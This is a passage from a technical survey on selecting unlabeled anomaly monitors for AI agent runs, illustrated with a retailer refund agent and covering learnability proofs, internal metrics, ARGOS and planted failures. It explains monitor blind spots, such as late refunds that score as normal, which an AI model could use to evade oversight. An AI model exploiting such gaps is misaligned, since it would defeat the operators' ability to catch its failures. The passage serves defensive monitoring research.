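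Pimentel, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection*, call this kind of problem undecidable without further information. If a share $\lambda$ of cases are anomalies, the distribution of all cases is

$$p(x) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{normal}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{anomaly}}(x).$$

Unlabeled data show only the overall distribution of runs, $p(x)$, and many different pairs of normal and anomalous distributions can combine to produce the same $p(x)$. A group of unusual runs could therefore belong to either distribution.

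Their experiments with images of handwritten digits show how much this can matter. One detector predicted each image's label and scored the image by how wrong the prediction was. Another, an autoencoder, compressed and rebuilt each image and scored it by the error in the rebuilt version. When the anomalies were about 600 zeros with false labels, a reviewer who checked 800 images would have found just under 500 of the anomalies with the label predictor and only 30 with the autoencoder. When the anomalies were digits that a weak classifier had misread, the autoencoder did well and the label predictor did not.

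*Hodoscope* leaves it to a person to decide what is a problem. Its evaluation therefore measures how many actions the person has to read before reaching a confirmed problem, rather than how well the tool classifies actions.

### What Fang and colleagues prove

The two-futures argument has a general form in the theory of out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs of a kind absent from the training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends the group's earlier conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, considers a procedure that receives only normal cases and returns one scoring function from a given set. The procedure counts as successful if the AUROC of the function it returns approaches that of the best function in the set, at a guaranteed rate, as the number of normal cases grows. This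 must hold for every combination of normal and anomalous data under consideration. Fang and colleagues had training detectors in mind, but the definition also fits selecting a monitor using only trusted runs, because a pool of candidate monitors is also a set of scoring functions.

It has been proved that no procedure succeeds for all possible combinations if the pool contains two monitors that rank some pair of runs in opposite orders. Nearly every useful pool meets this condition. In the ten-run table, for instance, monitor A scores the double refund (run 4) above the late refund (run 5), and monitor B does the reverse.

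Suppose half of all normal runs get the same scores as run 4 and the other half get the same scores as run 5. If every future failure also scores like run 4, monitor A has an AUROC of 0.75 and monitor B has 0.25, counting ties as half. If every failure instead scores like run 5, the figures swap, even though the normal runs are the same.

The failures in this calculation look exactly like normal runs, but the two-futures example has the same problem even if no normal run ever resembles a loop or a leak. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a related result for training a detector in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Even when normal and anomalous cases never overlap, no method that learns only from normal cases can always learn to tell the two apart, however many normal cases it may ask for. Infinitely many normal distributions fit any finite sample,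 and they leave different regions for the anomalies.

### Every score has a blind spot

A monitor reduces each run to one number, so runs that differ in important ways can have the same score. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) uses this to construct, for any scoring method, anomalies that it cannot detect. The anomalies have the same distribution of scores as normal cases, but the cases with each score are distributed differently. The monitor therefore flags the same share of anomalies as of normal cases, which is no better than guessing. This works even if the monitor's designer knows the normal distribution perfectly, provided that cases with the same score still vary.

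Late refunds are such a blind spot for a monitor that counts tool calls. A monitor that compares the refund date with the return window would catch them all but miss a leaked address. The proof covers only monitors that evaluate one case at a time. A monitor that examines a whole week of runs might detect that refunds had become more common, even if each refund looked ordinary.

### Choosing what counts as rare

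Anomaly detection often assumes that anomalies lie where data are sparse. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes this idea precise and shows where the missing assumption enters. Let $Q$ be the distribution that produces the runs and $\mu$ a reference distribution that the operator chooses. The density $h(x)$ measures how common runs like $x$ are under $Q$ compared with $\mu$. A run $x$ is anomalous if $h(x) \le \rho$, where the operator also chooses the level $\rho$.

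With both choices made, the operator can compare detectors without labels. Steinwart and colleagues measure a detector's error as

$$R = \frac{1}{1+\rho}\,F + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,M,$$

where $F$ is the share of real runs that the detector flags and $M$ is the share of the reference distribution that it lets pass. The operator can estimate $F$ from unlabeled runs, with known accuracy, and calculate $M$ from $\mu$.

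The answer still depends on $\mu$. The retailer's two monitors both have $F = 0.05$. With $\rho = 1$ and a reference made up of looping runs like those in the table, the loop monitor misses 10% of the runs and has an error of 0.075, while the access monitor misses 95% and has an error of 0.50. With a reference made up of leaks, the errors swap, so the choice of reference, rather than labeled incidents, determines which monitor ranks higher.

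Many standard methods make this choice implicitly. According to Steinwart and colleagues, detectors based on nearest neighbours or mixtures of bell curves use a uniform reference. But whether a distribution is uniform depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose 10% of refunds are spread evenly between \$1 and \$10 and 90% between \$10 and \$100. The density is 0.011 per dollar at \$5 and 0.010 at \$50, so a \$5 refund looks slightly more normal. If the retailer records the base-10 logarithm of the same amounts instead, the densities become 0.13 and 1.15, and the \$5 refund looks nine times rarer than the \$50 one.

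Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, even when the true density is known, someone can re-encode the data without losing information so that the densities rank the cases in any chosen order. With two or more variables, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of one normal and one anomalous case while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

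Le Lan and Dinh's proofs assume continuous data with a positive density everywhere. Tool calls and words are discrete, so the proofs do not apply to them directly, but Le Lan and Dinh point out that the way people divide text or events into categories is similarly arbitrary. In the retailer's case, a monitor that scores each action by how surprising it is would give different scores depending on whether order lookups and parcel lookups count as one action or two.

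Zhang and colleagues question how much this explains. They argue that if anomalies never occur in normal data, their true density is zero in every encoding, so a perfect density model would detect them all. They therefore attribute missed anomalies to errors in the models. Le Lan and Dinh reply that nobody knows whether anomalies fall outside the normal range, and that a little noise in the data is enough to make the ranges overlap. For the retailer, whether the ranges overlap probably depends on the type of failure. A refund on an order number that doesn't exist may never occur in a trusted run, but a late refund can be indistinguishable from a proper one if the monitor doesn't record the delivery date.

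Choosing the model that best predicts held-out trusted runs is risky. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million equally likely normal cases and 10,000 possible anomalies. A model that wrongly spreads 1% of its probability over the anomalies assigns each one a higher probability than any normal case. Yet its average log-probability on normal cases falls only from −13.816 to −13.826, which an operator could easily overlook.

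They also found a case in which the less accurate model was the better detector. They treated one image generator as the true source of normal images, briefly trained another on its output, and used both to detect photographs of celebrities. The true model had an AUROC of 0.96 and the partly trained one 0.98.

### What the theorems leave open

These results concern guarantees against every possible kind of failure, so they don't show that a selection method will usually do badly on the failures agents actually produce. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data have helpful properties, and they prove that some such properties are enough. For example, a method can learn to detect anomalies from normal cases if every anomaly is at least a fixed distance from every possible normal case. If the normal cases also lie within a region of limited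 size, we can say in advance how many examples the method needs. It is also enough to limit how abruptly the density can change, as long as normal and anomalous cases don't overlap. However, a late refund may differ from a proper one only by a date, so the distance between them would be tiny on most measures.

Selection would also be easier if one detector were close to the best against all the failures in question. Fang and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possible normal distributions and the data are bounded, a detector with close to the lowest possible error can be learned if and only if this condition holds. Neither of the retailer's two monitors meets it, but a new monitor that caught nearly 90% of both loops and leaks, with no more false alarms, would come close.

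The retailer can also use trusted runs to rule out monitors. It can drop one that flags 40% of those runs, or one that gives every run the same score. If two monitors measure nearly the same thing, it makes sense to keep the one with fewer false alarms.

### The assumption behind each approach

To go further, an operator has to assume something about the failures. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that such assumptions are critical but often remain implicit. The main approaches to choosing a monitor without labels rely on one or more of the following:

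- Failures stand apart from normal runs. Some internal metrics favour a monitor that gives a few runs much higher scores than the rest. This could work for loops, but the run that stands out may also be a harmless refund for an order in twelve parcels.
- Good monitors agree. Other internal metrics favour the monitor whose ranking is closest to those of the other candidates. If the retailer's pool contains nine versions of the loop monitor and one access monitor, the loop monitors will agree with one another and win, even in the future where every failure is a leak.
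- Real failures resemble planted ones. An operator can create failures on purpose and see which monitor catches them. Steinwart and colleagues show that artificial anomalies are a sound basis for training a detector if they come from the chosen reference distribution. The operator still has to guess which reference matches the real failures, and a retailer that plants only loops will choose the loop monitor.
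- Failures resemble past ones elsewhere. A learned selector uses labeled datasets from other settings to predict which monitor will do best. Röchner and colleagues consider this a much stronger basis than having no labels at all, provided the datasets share features such as the type of data and the type of anomaly. They warn that a common label such as "medical" or "cybersecurity" is not enough. The retailer can easily find datasets with similar data, but cannot match the type of anomaly without already knowing whether to expect loops or leaks.

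## Internal metrics: judging monitors by their scores and their agreement

An internal metric rates monitors using only the unlabeled runs and the scores the monitors give them. The operator computes it for every candidate monitor and picks the one with the best value. Some metrics rate each monitor separately, while others compare the monitors with one another. Researchers developed these metrics on tables, graphs, machine sounds, medical images and particle collisions, so it is unclear how well they would work on agent runs. Even for machine sounds, *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) describes choosing a detector without labels as an open problem.

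### Gaps between scores

If a monitor works well, failures should get high scores and good runs low ones, with a gap in between. Statisticians have many indices for how well a set of numbers splits into two groups, and Ma and colleagues tried ten of them on anomaly scores. One of the better ones was the Xie–Beni index. To compute it, the operator puts the highest-scoring runs in a group $O$ of suspected failures and all others in a group $I$. If $c_O$ and $c_I$ are the average scores of the two groups and $n$ is the number of runs, the index is

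$$\mathrm{XB} = \frac{\sum_{j \in O}(s_j - c_O)^2 + \sum_{j \in I}(s_j - c_I)^2}{n\,(c_O - c_I)^2}.$$

The top of the fraction measures the spread within the groups and the bottom measures the gap between them. Lower values are better, and 0 is perfect. The operator has to decide how many runs go into $O$. Ma and colleagues used the true number of outliers, which a real operator wouldn't know.

Suppose the retailer adds a third monitor, C, to the two that scored its refund agent's ten runs. Monitor C gives 0.9 to two harmless runs, the order in twelve parcels (run 3) and the conversation in Portuguese (run 7). It gives 0.1 to everything else, including the two failures, the double refund (run 4) and the late refund (run 5). The scores within each group are identical, so C gets a perfect Xie–Beni value of 0 even though it misses both failures. It would get the same value if it gave 0.9 to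 the two failures and 0.1 to the other runs.

| Monitor | Two highest-scoring runs | Xie–Beni (lower is better) | Contrast score margin (higher is better) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 3 | 0.049 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| B | 7 and 5 | 0.110 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| C | 3 and 7 | 0 | infinite | 0.38 |

In this example the index ranks the three monitors in exactly the wrong order. Ma and colleagues similarly point out that a detector that gives each case a 0 or a 1 at random would also look good.

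The index also changes when someone rescales the scores. If the retailer cubes all of monitor A's scores, every run keeps its place in the ranking, so AUROC and average precision stay the same. But the Xie–Beni value falls from 0.049 to 0.010, because cubing pushes the low scores together. The index can therefore favour a monitor just because of the scale of its scores.

The contrast score margin in the table is a more recent use of the same idea. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, used it to tune detectors that find unusual nodes in a graph, such as suspicious accounts in a network. The operator again takes the $k$ highest-scoring cases as suspected anomalies and computes

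$$T = \frac{\mu_O - \mu_I}{\sqrt{\sigma_O^2 + \sigma_I^2}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores in each group. An older version compared the top $k$ cases only with the next $k$, but Li and colleagues found it unstable and used all the remaining cases.

They also prove that maximising $T$ keeps both false alarms and missed anomalies low. However, the proof assumes $O$ is the set of true anomalies, whereas in practice $O$ is whatever the detector scores highest. The gap $\mu_O - \mu_I$ is then positive even for a detector that gets everything wrong, so the retailer could still end up choosing monitor C.

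Li and colleagues tested ten graph detectors on up to ten datasets each. For eight of the detectors, the settings with the highest margin had a better AUROC than the median setting, by 0.6% to 5.6% on average. The metric failed when they used it to compare detectors. Its correlation with AUROC was 0.07 on one dataset and −0.49 on another, where detectors with higher margins tended to be worse. They advise using the metric only to choose settings within one method. The retailer might therefore use it to choose a layer for an activation monitor, but not to choose between activation distance and step count.

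Li and colleagues also assume that the operator roughly knows the share of anomalies. Their results stayed stable unless $k$ was very far from the true number. That stability is little help to a retailer whose failure rate could be one in five or one in ten thousand.

### The size of the normal region

Each monitor with a threshold divides all possible runs into those it accepts as normal and those it flags. If two monitors accept the same share of real runs, there's a case for preferring the one with the smaller accepted region, since it has drawn a tighter boundary around normal behaviour. Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, turns this into two metrics. Let $A_u$ be the region that a monitor accepts at threshold $u$, $P(A_u)$ the share of real runs inside it, and $V(A_u)$ its volume. The Mass-Volume curve gives the smallest accepted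 volume that contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the runs:

$$\mathrm{MV}(\alpha) = \min_{u:\,P(A_u) \ge \alpha} V(A_u).$$

The Excess-Mass curve, which Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015) introduced in *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves*, charges a price $t$ for each unit of volume:

$$\mathrm{EM}(t) = \max_u \,\big[P(A_u) - t\,V(A_u)\big].$$

Goix summarises each curve by the area under part of it, using values of $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.999 for Mass-Volume. A smaller area is better for Mass-Volume, and a larger area is better for Excess-Mass. A monitor that ranks runs by their true density, with the rarest runs scoring highest, gets the best possible result on both metrics.

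Excess-Mass relies on the assumption that failures lie where runs are sparse. It is another form of Steinwart and colleagues' error measure, with a uniform reference distribution, so it has the weakness described earlier. Recording refunds as logarithms instead of dollars can change which of two monitors has the smaller accepted region.

Goix tested both metrics on 12 datasets with three detectors, which gives 36 comparisons between pairs of detectors. When the detectors were trained only on normal data, Excess-Mass picked the one with the higher AUROC in 28 of the 36 comparisons (78%) and Mass-Volume did so in 75%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. However, Ma and colleagues found neither metric useful with a pool of 297 candidates.

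Excess-Mass performed worst on the wilt dataset, where it ranked the three detectors, with AUROCs of 0.698, 0.491 and 0.325, in reverse order. Goix suggests that the anomalies there may form a cluster close to the normal data. Late refunds might also cluster near normal data, since they resemble proper refunds in almost every respect.

The volumes are also hard to estimate. Goix scatters random points over the space and counts how many fall inside the accepted region, which works only for continuous data with fewer than about eight columns. For wider tables, he repeatedly picks five columns at random, fits the detector to those columns alone, and averages the results over 50 draws. This misses any pattern that involves more than five columns. An agent run has no fixed columns, so the retailer would first have to reduce each run to a few numbers, such as step count, refund amount and response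 time. A monitor that reads the wording of a conversation has no accepted region in that space, so the metric can't rate it.

Ma and colleagues describe a simpler version that measures the length of the interval containing most of the scores, instead of a volume in the data. This would work with any monitor, but it rewards tightly packed scores, so monitor C would again do well.

### How easily a run separates from the rest

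A metric that uses both the scores and the runs themselves can avoid some of these problems. Marques, Campello and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, propose IREOS (Internal, Relative Evaluation of Outlier Solutions), which measures whether the high-scoring cases are easy to separate from all the others. For each case $x_j$, they train a classifier to draw a boundary between that one case and the rest of the data. An isolated case leaves room for a wide margin, while a case in the middle of a crowd needs a tight, curved boundary. The result is a separability $p(x_j, \gamma)$ between 0 and 1, where $\gamma$ controls how curved the boundary can be. They convert the monitor's scores into weights $w_j$, which estimate the probability that each case is an outlier, and compute

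$$\mathrm{IREOS} = \frac{1}{n_\gamma}\sum_{l=1}^{n_\gamma} \frac{\sum_j p(x_j, \gamma_l)\, w_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

This is the average separability of the cases the monitor scores as outliers, averaged again over $n_\gamma$ values of $\gamma$ so that the operator doesn't have to pick one. Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents a monitor from improving its result by giving every case a high score.

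IREOS gives a low value to a monitor that assigns zeros and ones at random, because most of the runs it flags resemble many others. But it can rate Monitor C above a perfect monitor. Suppose the conversation in Portuguese has a separability of 0.9, the twelve-parcel order 0.8, the double refund 0.5 and the late refund 0.3. Monitor C, which splits its weight equally between the first two, gets 0.85. A perfect monitor, which splits its weight equally between the two refund failures, gets 0.40. IREOS therefore measures whether a monitor finds unusual runs, but not whether those runs are failures.

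Groups of similar outliers need special treatment because each member has low separability. In the earlier example of 30 runs in which the agent opened a neighbour's order, each run is close to 29 others. Marques and colleagues let the operator set a maximum clump size $m$. When the classifier separates one case from the rest, the penalty for putting another case $x_j$ on the wrong side is $C\,(1/m)^{w_j}$, where $C$ is a large constant. With $m = 30$, the penalty for misplacing a run that the monitor considers an outlier is a thirtieth of the penalty for one it considers normal. A monitor that flags the whole group can then get a good value, but it would get a much worse one with $m = 1$. The right setting depends on how many similar failures the retailer expects, which it can't determine from unlabeled runs.

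IREOS needs a vector for each run. An operator could get one from a text embedding model, but then only runs with unusual wording would be separable, so IREOS would probably favour a monitor based on text distance. If the vectors were tool-call counts, it would probably favour monitors that count tool calls. The operator would therefore be choosing a monitor indirectly by choosing the vectors.

### The spread of scores on trusted runs

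An operator with trusted runs can also check how much a monitor's scores vary when nothing is wrong. If they vary a lot, failures need very high scores to stand out. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, make this precise for detectors that listen for faults in industrial machines. Their detectors score a recording by the logarithm of its distance to the nearest normal recording. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the average scores of faulty and normal recordings, and is positive, then

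$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + V_{\text{normal}} + V_{\text{faulty}}},$$

where the $V$ terms are the variances of the two sets of scores. This holds for any distribution, but it can be loose. With $\Delta = 1$ and both variances equal to 0.5, it guarantees an AUROC of only 0.5, although the true figure would be 0.84 if both sets of scores followed bell curves.

Trusted runs supply only one of the three quantities, $V_{\text{normal}}$. The simplest selection rule is to ignore the other two and choose the monitor with the smallest $V_{\text{normal}}$. Wilkinghoff and Tan tried this on 174 selection tasks with 208 candidate detectors each. The chosen detector's AUROC was on average 5.5 percentage points below the best candidate's, compared with 7.9 points for a random choice.

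So the variance contains some information, but it has obvious flaws as a metric. A monitor that gives every run the same score has zero variance, the best possible value, even though it can't tell runs apart. Taking the square root of every distance cuts the variance of the log distances to a quarter without changing the ranking. Wilkinghoff and Tan also found that the typical variance differed greatly between the four audio models they tested, so it was a poor guide to which model was best. When they compared two ways of computing the score, one had the lower variance for every candidate and dataset, so selecting by variance would always have favoured it, whether or not it was better.

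They did better by estimating $\Delta$ and $V_{\text{faulty}}$ from artificial anomalies. The best versions reduced the average loss to 4.3 points, but performance depended heavily on how they made the anomalies. Using some kinds of anomalies was no better than choosing at random.

### Agreement between monitors

The other family of metrics is based on the idea that good monitors resemble each other because they find the same failures, while bad monitors make different errors. Ma and colleagues adapted four such metrics from other fields.

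Model centrality is the most direct. If $B_{ii'}$ measures how similarly monitors $i$ and $i'$ rank the runs, the centrality of monitor $i$ in a pool of $N$ is its average similarity to all the others:

$$\mathrm{MC}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i' \ne i} B_{ii'}.$$

The operator picks the monitor with the highest value. A common choice for $B$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

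UDR (unsupervised disentanglement ranking) comes from research on neural networks. Its developers trained each network several times from different random starting points and preferred settings that gave similar results each time. For anomaly detection, Ma and colleagues compare versions of one detection method with different settings and take the median similarity, so a method scores well if its rankings barely change with its settings. They doubt that this is a realistic sign of quality, since most detectors are sensitive to their settings. A stable monitor can also be useless, as when it ranks runs by transcript length, which gives nearly the same ranking in characters, words or tokens even where longer runs are no more likely to fail.

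HITS is an algorithm for ranking web pages, in which a page matters more if important pages link to it. Here each monitor $i$ has a trust value $h_i$ and each run $j$ has a suspicion value $a_j$. If monitor $i$ ranks run $j$ in place $r_{ij}$, the algorithm repeatedly updates

$$a_j \propto \sum_i \frac{h_i}{r_{ij}}, \qquad h_i \propto \sum_j \frac{a_j}{r_{ij}}$$

until the values settle. A run becomes more suspicious when trusted monitors rank it near the top, and a monitor becomes more trusted when it ranks suspicious runs near the top.

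The iterative ensemble builds its own substitute for labels, a "pseudo ground truth", in four steps:

1. It replaces each monitor's scores with 1/rank, so the top run gets 1, the next 1/2, and so on.
2. It averages these values over all monitors to get a target ranking.
3. It takes the monitor that agrees most with the target and adds it to a selected group, provided that the group's new average agrees with the target at least as well as its existing members did on average. The group's average then becomes the new target.
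4. It repeats the third step until no monitors are left or an addition fails the test. The final value for each monitor is its rank correlation with the target.

Marques and colleagues object to treating an ensemble's output as the truth. They argue that if the operator believes the ensemble's ranking, using it directly makes more sense than looking for the single monitor closest to it. If the operator has no reason to believe it, the ensemble is just one more candidate.

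### When near-copies outvote a good monitor

Monitors can agree because they detect the same failures or because they make the same mistakes. Suppose the retailer's pool has four monitors. Monitor D compares refunds with the order database and ranks both failures first. The other three measure a run's length in characters (L1), tokens (L2) and messages (L3). The table shows how they rank five of the ten runs, with 1 as the most suspicious.

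| Run | Outcome | D | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, order in twelve parcels | good | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4, double refund | failure | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5, late refund | failure | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 7, customer writes in Portuguese | good | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8, customer angry about refusal | good | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Monitor D has an AUROC of 1 on these runs, and the length monitors have an AUROC of 0. However, the length monitors' rank correlations with each other are 0.8 or 0.9, and their correlations with D are between −0.5 and −0.7. Model centrality therefore ranks D, the best monitor, last with a score of −0.60, and gives the length monitors 0.40, 0.33 and 0.40.

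HITS does not correct this. If all four monitors start with equal trust, one round of updates gives D a trust value of 3.98, compared with 4.76 to 4.97 for the others. Runs 3 and 8 become the most suspicious because three monitors rank them at the top. In the next round, D's trust value falls from 80% to 77% of the highest.

*A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection of Electric Vehicle Interior Sounds* (2025) also warns that models with similar outputs can mislead the centrality metric. The risk is high for agent monitors because variants are so easy to create. The activation monitor described earlier has 128 versions if the operator tries every layer and every way of combining steps. In a pool with ten other monitors, those 128 would determine the outcome of almost any vote.

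The make-up of the pool may also have affected Ma and colleagues' results, in which agreement metrics did better than random choice. Of their 297 candidates, 81 were versions of isolation forest, a method that scores a case by how few random splits of the data it takes to isolate it. Isolation forest was also the strongest method on average. A pool with as many versions of a weak method could have given a different result.

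Operators can partly fix this by grouping monitors whose rankings are nearly the same and giving each group one vote. The retailer's length monitors would then share one vote and tie with D, so the pool would at least not favour the wrong one. The operator still has to decide how similar two monitors must be to count as one, and two monitors that agree because they detect the same failures would also be reduced to one vote.

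### Averaging instead of choosing

The operator can also average the scores of all the monitors instead of choosing one. If the monitors make different mistakes, some of them cancel out. This happens with monitors A and B on the original ten runs. Their average score ranks the double refund first and the late refund fifth, for an AUROC of 0.81 and an average precision of 0.70. The AUROC equals monitor B's, and the average precision is higher than A's 0.67 and B's 0.50.

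The scores need a common scale first, or the monitor with the largest numbers will dominate. An operator with trusted runs can standardise the scores as Naagarajan and Streif do. Averaging ranks instead needs no trusted runs, but it discards the difference between a slightly unusual run and an extremely unusual one.

Near-copies also distort averaged ranks. Averaging the ranks of D and the three length monitors puts the double refund in joint third place and the late refund last, for an AUROC of 0.08. If the retailer first averages the three length monitors and then averages the result with D, the AUROC rises to 0.42. This is still worse than guessing, because half of the average comes from a length monitor that is always wrong.

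Averaging can also hide a failure that only one monitor detects. Suppose one of ten monitors scores a data leak five standard deviations above normal, and the other nine score it 0. The average is 0.5. A harmless run that scores one standard deviation above normal on every monitor averages 1 and ranks higher. Ranking by the highest score would put the leak first, but then a single erratic monitor could fill the top of the list with false alarms.

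The operator also has to keep applying every monitor to each new run. This takes little compute for step counts and text distances, but more if the pool includes several language-model judges.

### Comparing current runs with a reference sample

Particle physicists have a similar selection problem. They search for unknown particles in huge numbers of collisions, with no confirmed examples of what they hope to find. What they do often have is a reference sample of ordinary collisions. Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues (2025), in *How to pick the best anomaly detector?*, use it in a metric called ARGOS (Above Random Gain Of SIC). At a given threshold, let $\varepsilon_{\text{data}}$ be the share of the new data that a detector flags and $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ the share of the reference sample. Then

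$$\mathrm{ARGOS} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{data}}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}}} - \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}}.$$

For the retailer, the new data would be last month's unlabeled runs and the reference would be trusted runs. Suppose two monitors each have a threshold that flags 1% of the trusted runs. If the first monitor flags 30 of 1,000 new runs, its ARGOS value is $0.03/0.1 - 0.1 = 0.20$. If the second flags 15, its value is 0.05. The first monitor is better by this metric because it finds more runs that don't resemble the trusted ones.

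The reason this can work is simple. Say a share $f$ of the new runs are failures, and the good ones among them resemble the trusted runs. A monitor with recall $r$ and false alarm rate $\varepsilon$ flags a share $f r + (1-f)\varepsilon$ of the new runs. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\mathrm{ARGOS} = f\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} - \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is SIC, the significance improvement characteristic, which physicists use to measure how much a detector strengthens the evidence for a new particle. The operator does not know $f$, but it is the same for all monitors, so at a fixed false alarm rate, the monitor with the highest ARGOS value also has the highest recall.

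In the example with two possible futures, the retailer could not choose between the loop monitor and the access monitor because its trusted runs contained neither loops nor leaks. But if the agent has already started getting stuck in loops, the loop monitor will flag more of the new runs than of the trusted ones, and ARGOS will favour it. ARGOS can't help choose a monitor for failures that haven't happened yet.

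Hein and colleagues tested ARGOS on simulated collisions from a public physics challenge, with a million ordinary events and a varying number of added signal events. They compared it with cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of a classifier's error. In one test, they used each metric to choose which stages of a neural network's training to keep. With the least accurate of their three reference samples, the SIC stayed above 10 down to around 900 signal events when they chose by cross-entropy, and down to around 600 when they chose by ARGOS. ARGOS was also better at choosing among 100 random settings, especially when there were few signal events. Cross-entropy averages over all events, nearly all of them ordinary, whereas ARGOS depends on the highest-scoring events.

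They also found that ARGOS rewards a detector for finding any difference between the new data and the reference sample, including differences unrelated to a signal. When they let ARGOS choose which measurements to use, it did well with a perfect reference sample, but they warn that with a realistic one it will be biased towards measurements that the reference represents badly. This weakness matters a great deal for agents because a retailer's trusted runs will rarely be a perfect reference sample. If they come mostly from simple refunds that software can check, ARGOS will favour monitors that flag complicated refunds. If the retailer opened in Portugal after collecting its trusted runs, ARGOS will favour monitors that flag runs in Portuguese.

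The ARGOS value is also harder to distinguish from chance when failures are rare. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of new runs gives the number of standard deviations by which the alarms exceed what the trusted runs predict. For the monitor with 30 alarms in 1,000 runs, this is 6.3, which is very unlikely to be chance. With a monitor that has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the retailer would need about 2,600 runs to reach three standard deviations if 1% of them were failures, and about 260,000 if 0.1% were. It would need more if it were choosing from a large pool of monitors, because the best of many can look good by luck. Hein and colleagues recommend checking the chosen detector on data that played no part in the choice.

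Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues (2026), in *AUCp*, apply a similar idea to medical images. They treat every unlabeled scan as diseased and every scan in a set of known healthy ones as healthy, then compute AUROC as if these labels were correct. On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, the result had a correlation of 0.96 or higher with the true AUROC across saved versions of one model. But 41% of the unlabeled scans in that test came from patients. If a share $f$ of the unlabeled cases are real anomalies and the rest resemble the reference, the expected value is

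$$f \times \text{AUROC} + \frac{1-f}{2}.$$

If half the runs are anomalous, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.9 gets 0.70 and one with 0.6 gets 0.55, so they are easy to tell apart. If only 1% are anomalous, they get 0.504 and 0.501. With 1,000 runs in each sample, chance alone moves this value by about 0.013, which is more than the difference between the two monitors. ARGOS should do somewhat better when anomalies are rare because it uses only the top of the ranking.

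For both metrics, the operator should fit the monitors on some of the trusted runs and use the others as the reference sample. A monitor usually gives lower scores to runs it was fitted on. If the retailer used the same runs for both, new runs would look more suspicious than they are, and the monitor that memorised the trusted runs most closely would tend to rank first.

### What each metric needs

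Some of the metrics can be computed on trusted runs alone, but Xie–Beni and the contrast score margin need a sample that includes failures. If the retailer used only trusted runs for these two, the highest-scoring runs would all be harmless, and a monitor would rate better for singling them out.

| Metric | Data needed | Can trusted runs supply it? | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie–Beni, contrast score margin | Unlabeled runs and a guess at the number of failures | No | Very low |
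| Mass-Volume, Excess-Mass | A few continuous numbers for each run | Yes | High |
| IREOS | Unlabeled runs, each as a vector, and a clump size | No | Very high |
| Variance of normal scores | Normal runs | Yes | Very low |
| Centrality, UDR, HITS, ensemble | Unlabeled runs scored by the whole pool | No | Low to moderate |
| ARGOS, AUCp | Unlabeled runs and a matching sample of normal runs | Yes, for the normal sample | Low |

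IREOS is sometimes too slow to use. In its basic form it trains one classifier for each run and each value of $\gamma$, so 1,000 runs and 100 values require 100,000 classifiers. Marques and colleagues reduce the computing time by using only each case's nearest neighbours, skipping cases with zero weight and dropping candidates that can no longer rank first. Even an approximate version took Ma and colleagues more than 16 days on their largest dataset, which had 49,534 cases. Model centrality took less than an hour on the same data, although it compares every pair of monitors, about 44,000 pairs for 297 candidates. HITS, the ensemble and a version of centrality that compares each monitor with only 18 others finished within ten minutes.

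These times exclude running the monitors, which may take much longer for agents. Scoring 1,000 runs with five judge models and five prompts each would take 25,000 transcript readings before the operator could compute any of these metrics. A retailer on a small budget could start with the cheap monitors and add judges only if it plans to keep using them.

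## Testing monitors on planted failures

Internal metrics can favour a monitor that flags harmless runs, because the operator doesn't know which runs are failures. To address this, the operator can introduce a known fault into copies of runs that went well, then check which monitor best separates the faulty copies from normal runs. AUROC is easy to compute because the operator knows which copies are faulty. But the result only helps in choosing a monitor if real failures resemble the planted ones.

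### The basic procedure

The idea comes from work on time series and images. Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, inserted artificial anomalies into data such as heartbeats and server loads, then picked the detector that found them best. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, did this for images in four steps:

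1. They split a small set of normal images into seeds and held-out images.
2. They turned the seeds into artificial anomalies, either by pasting a piece of an image elsewhere in the same image or by blending two images with an image generator.
3. They mixed the artificial anomalies with the held-out normal images.
4. They scored the mixture with every candidate detector and picked the one with the highest AUROC.

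Comparing monitors this way doesn't take many planted anomalies. In one test on birds and flowers, using only the five hardest artificial anomalies to rank ten detectors was about as accurate as using the full set.

The retailer would need to split its trusted runs into three groups: one to fit the monitors, one to use as seeds and one to hold out as normal runs. It should also score each seed before and after adding the fault, to measure how much the fault changed the score. A refund for twelve parcels, for example, has a high step count with or without a fault.

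### Five faults in a refund run

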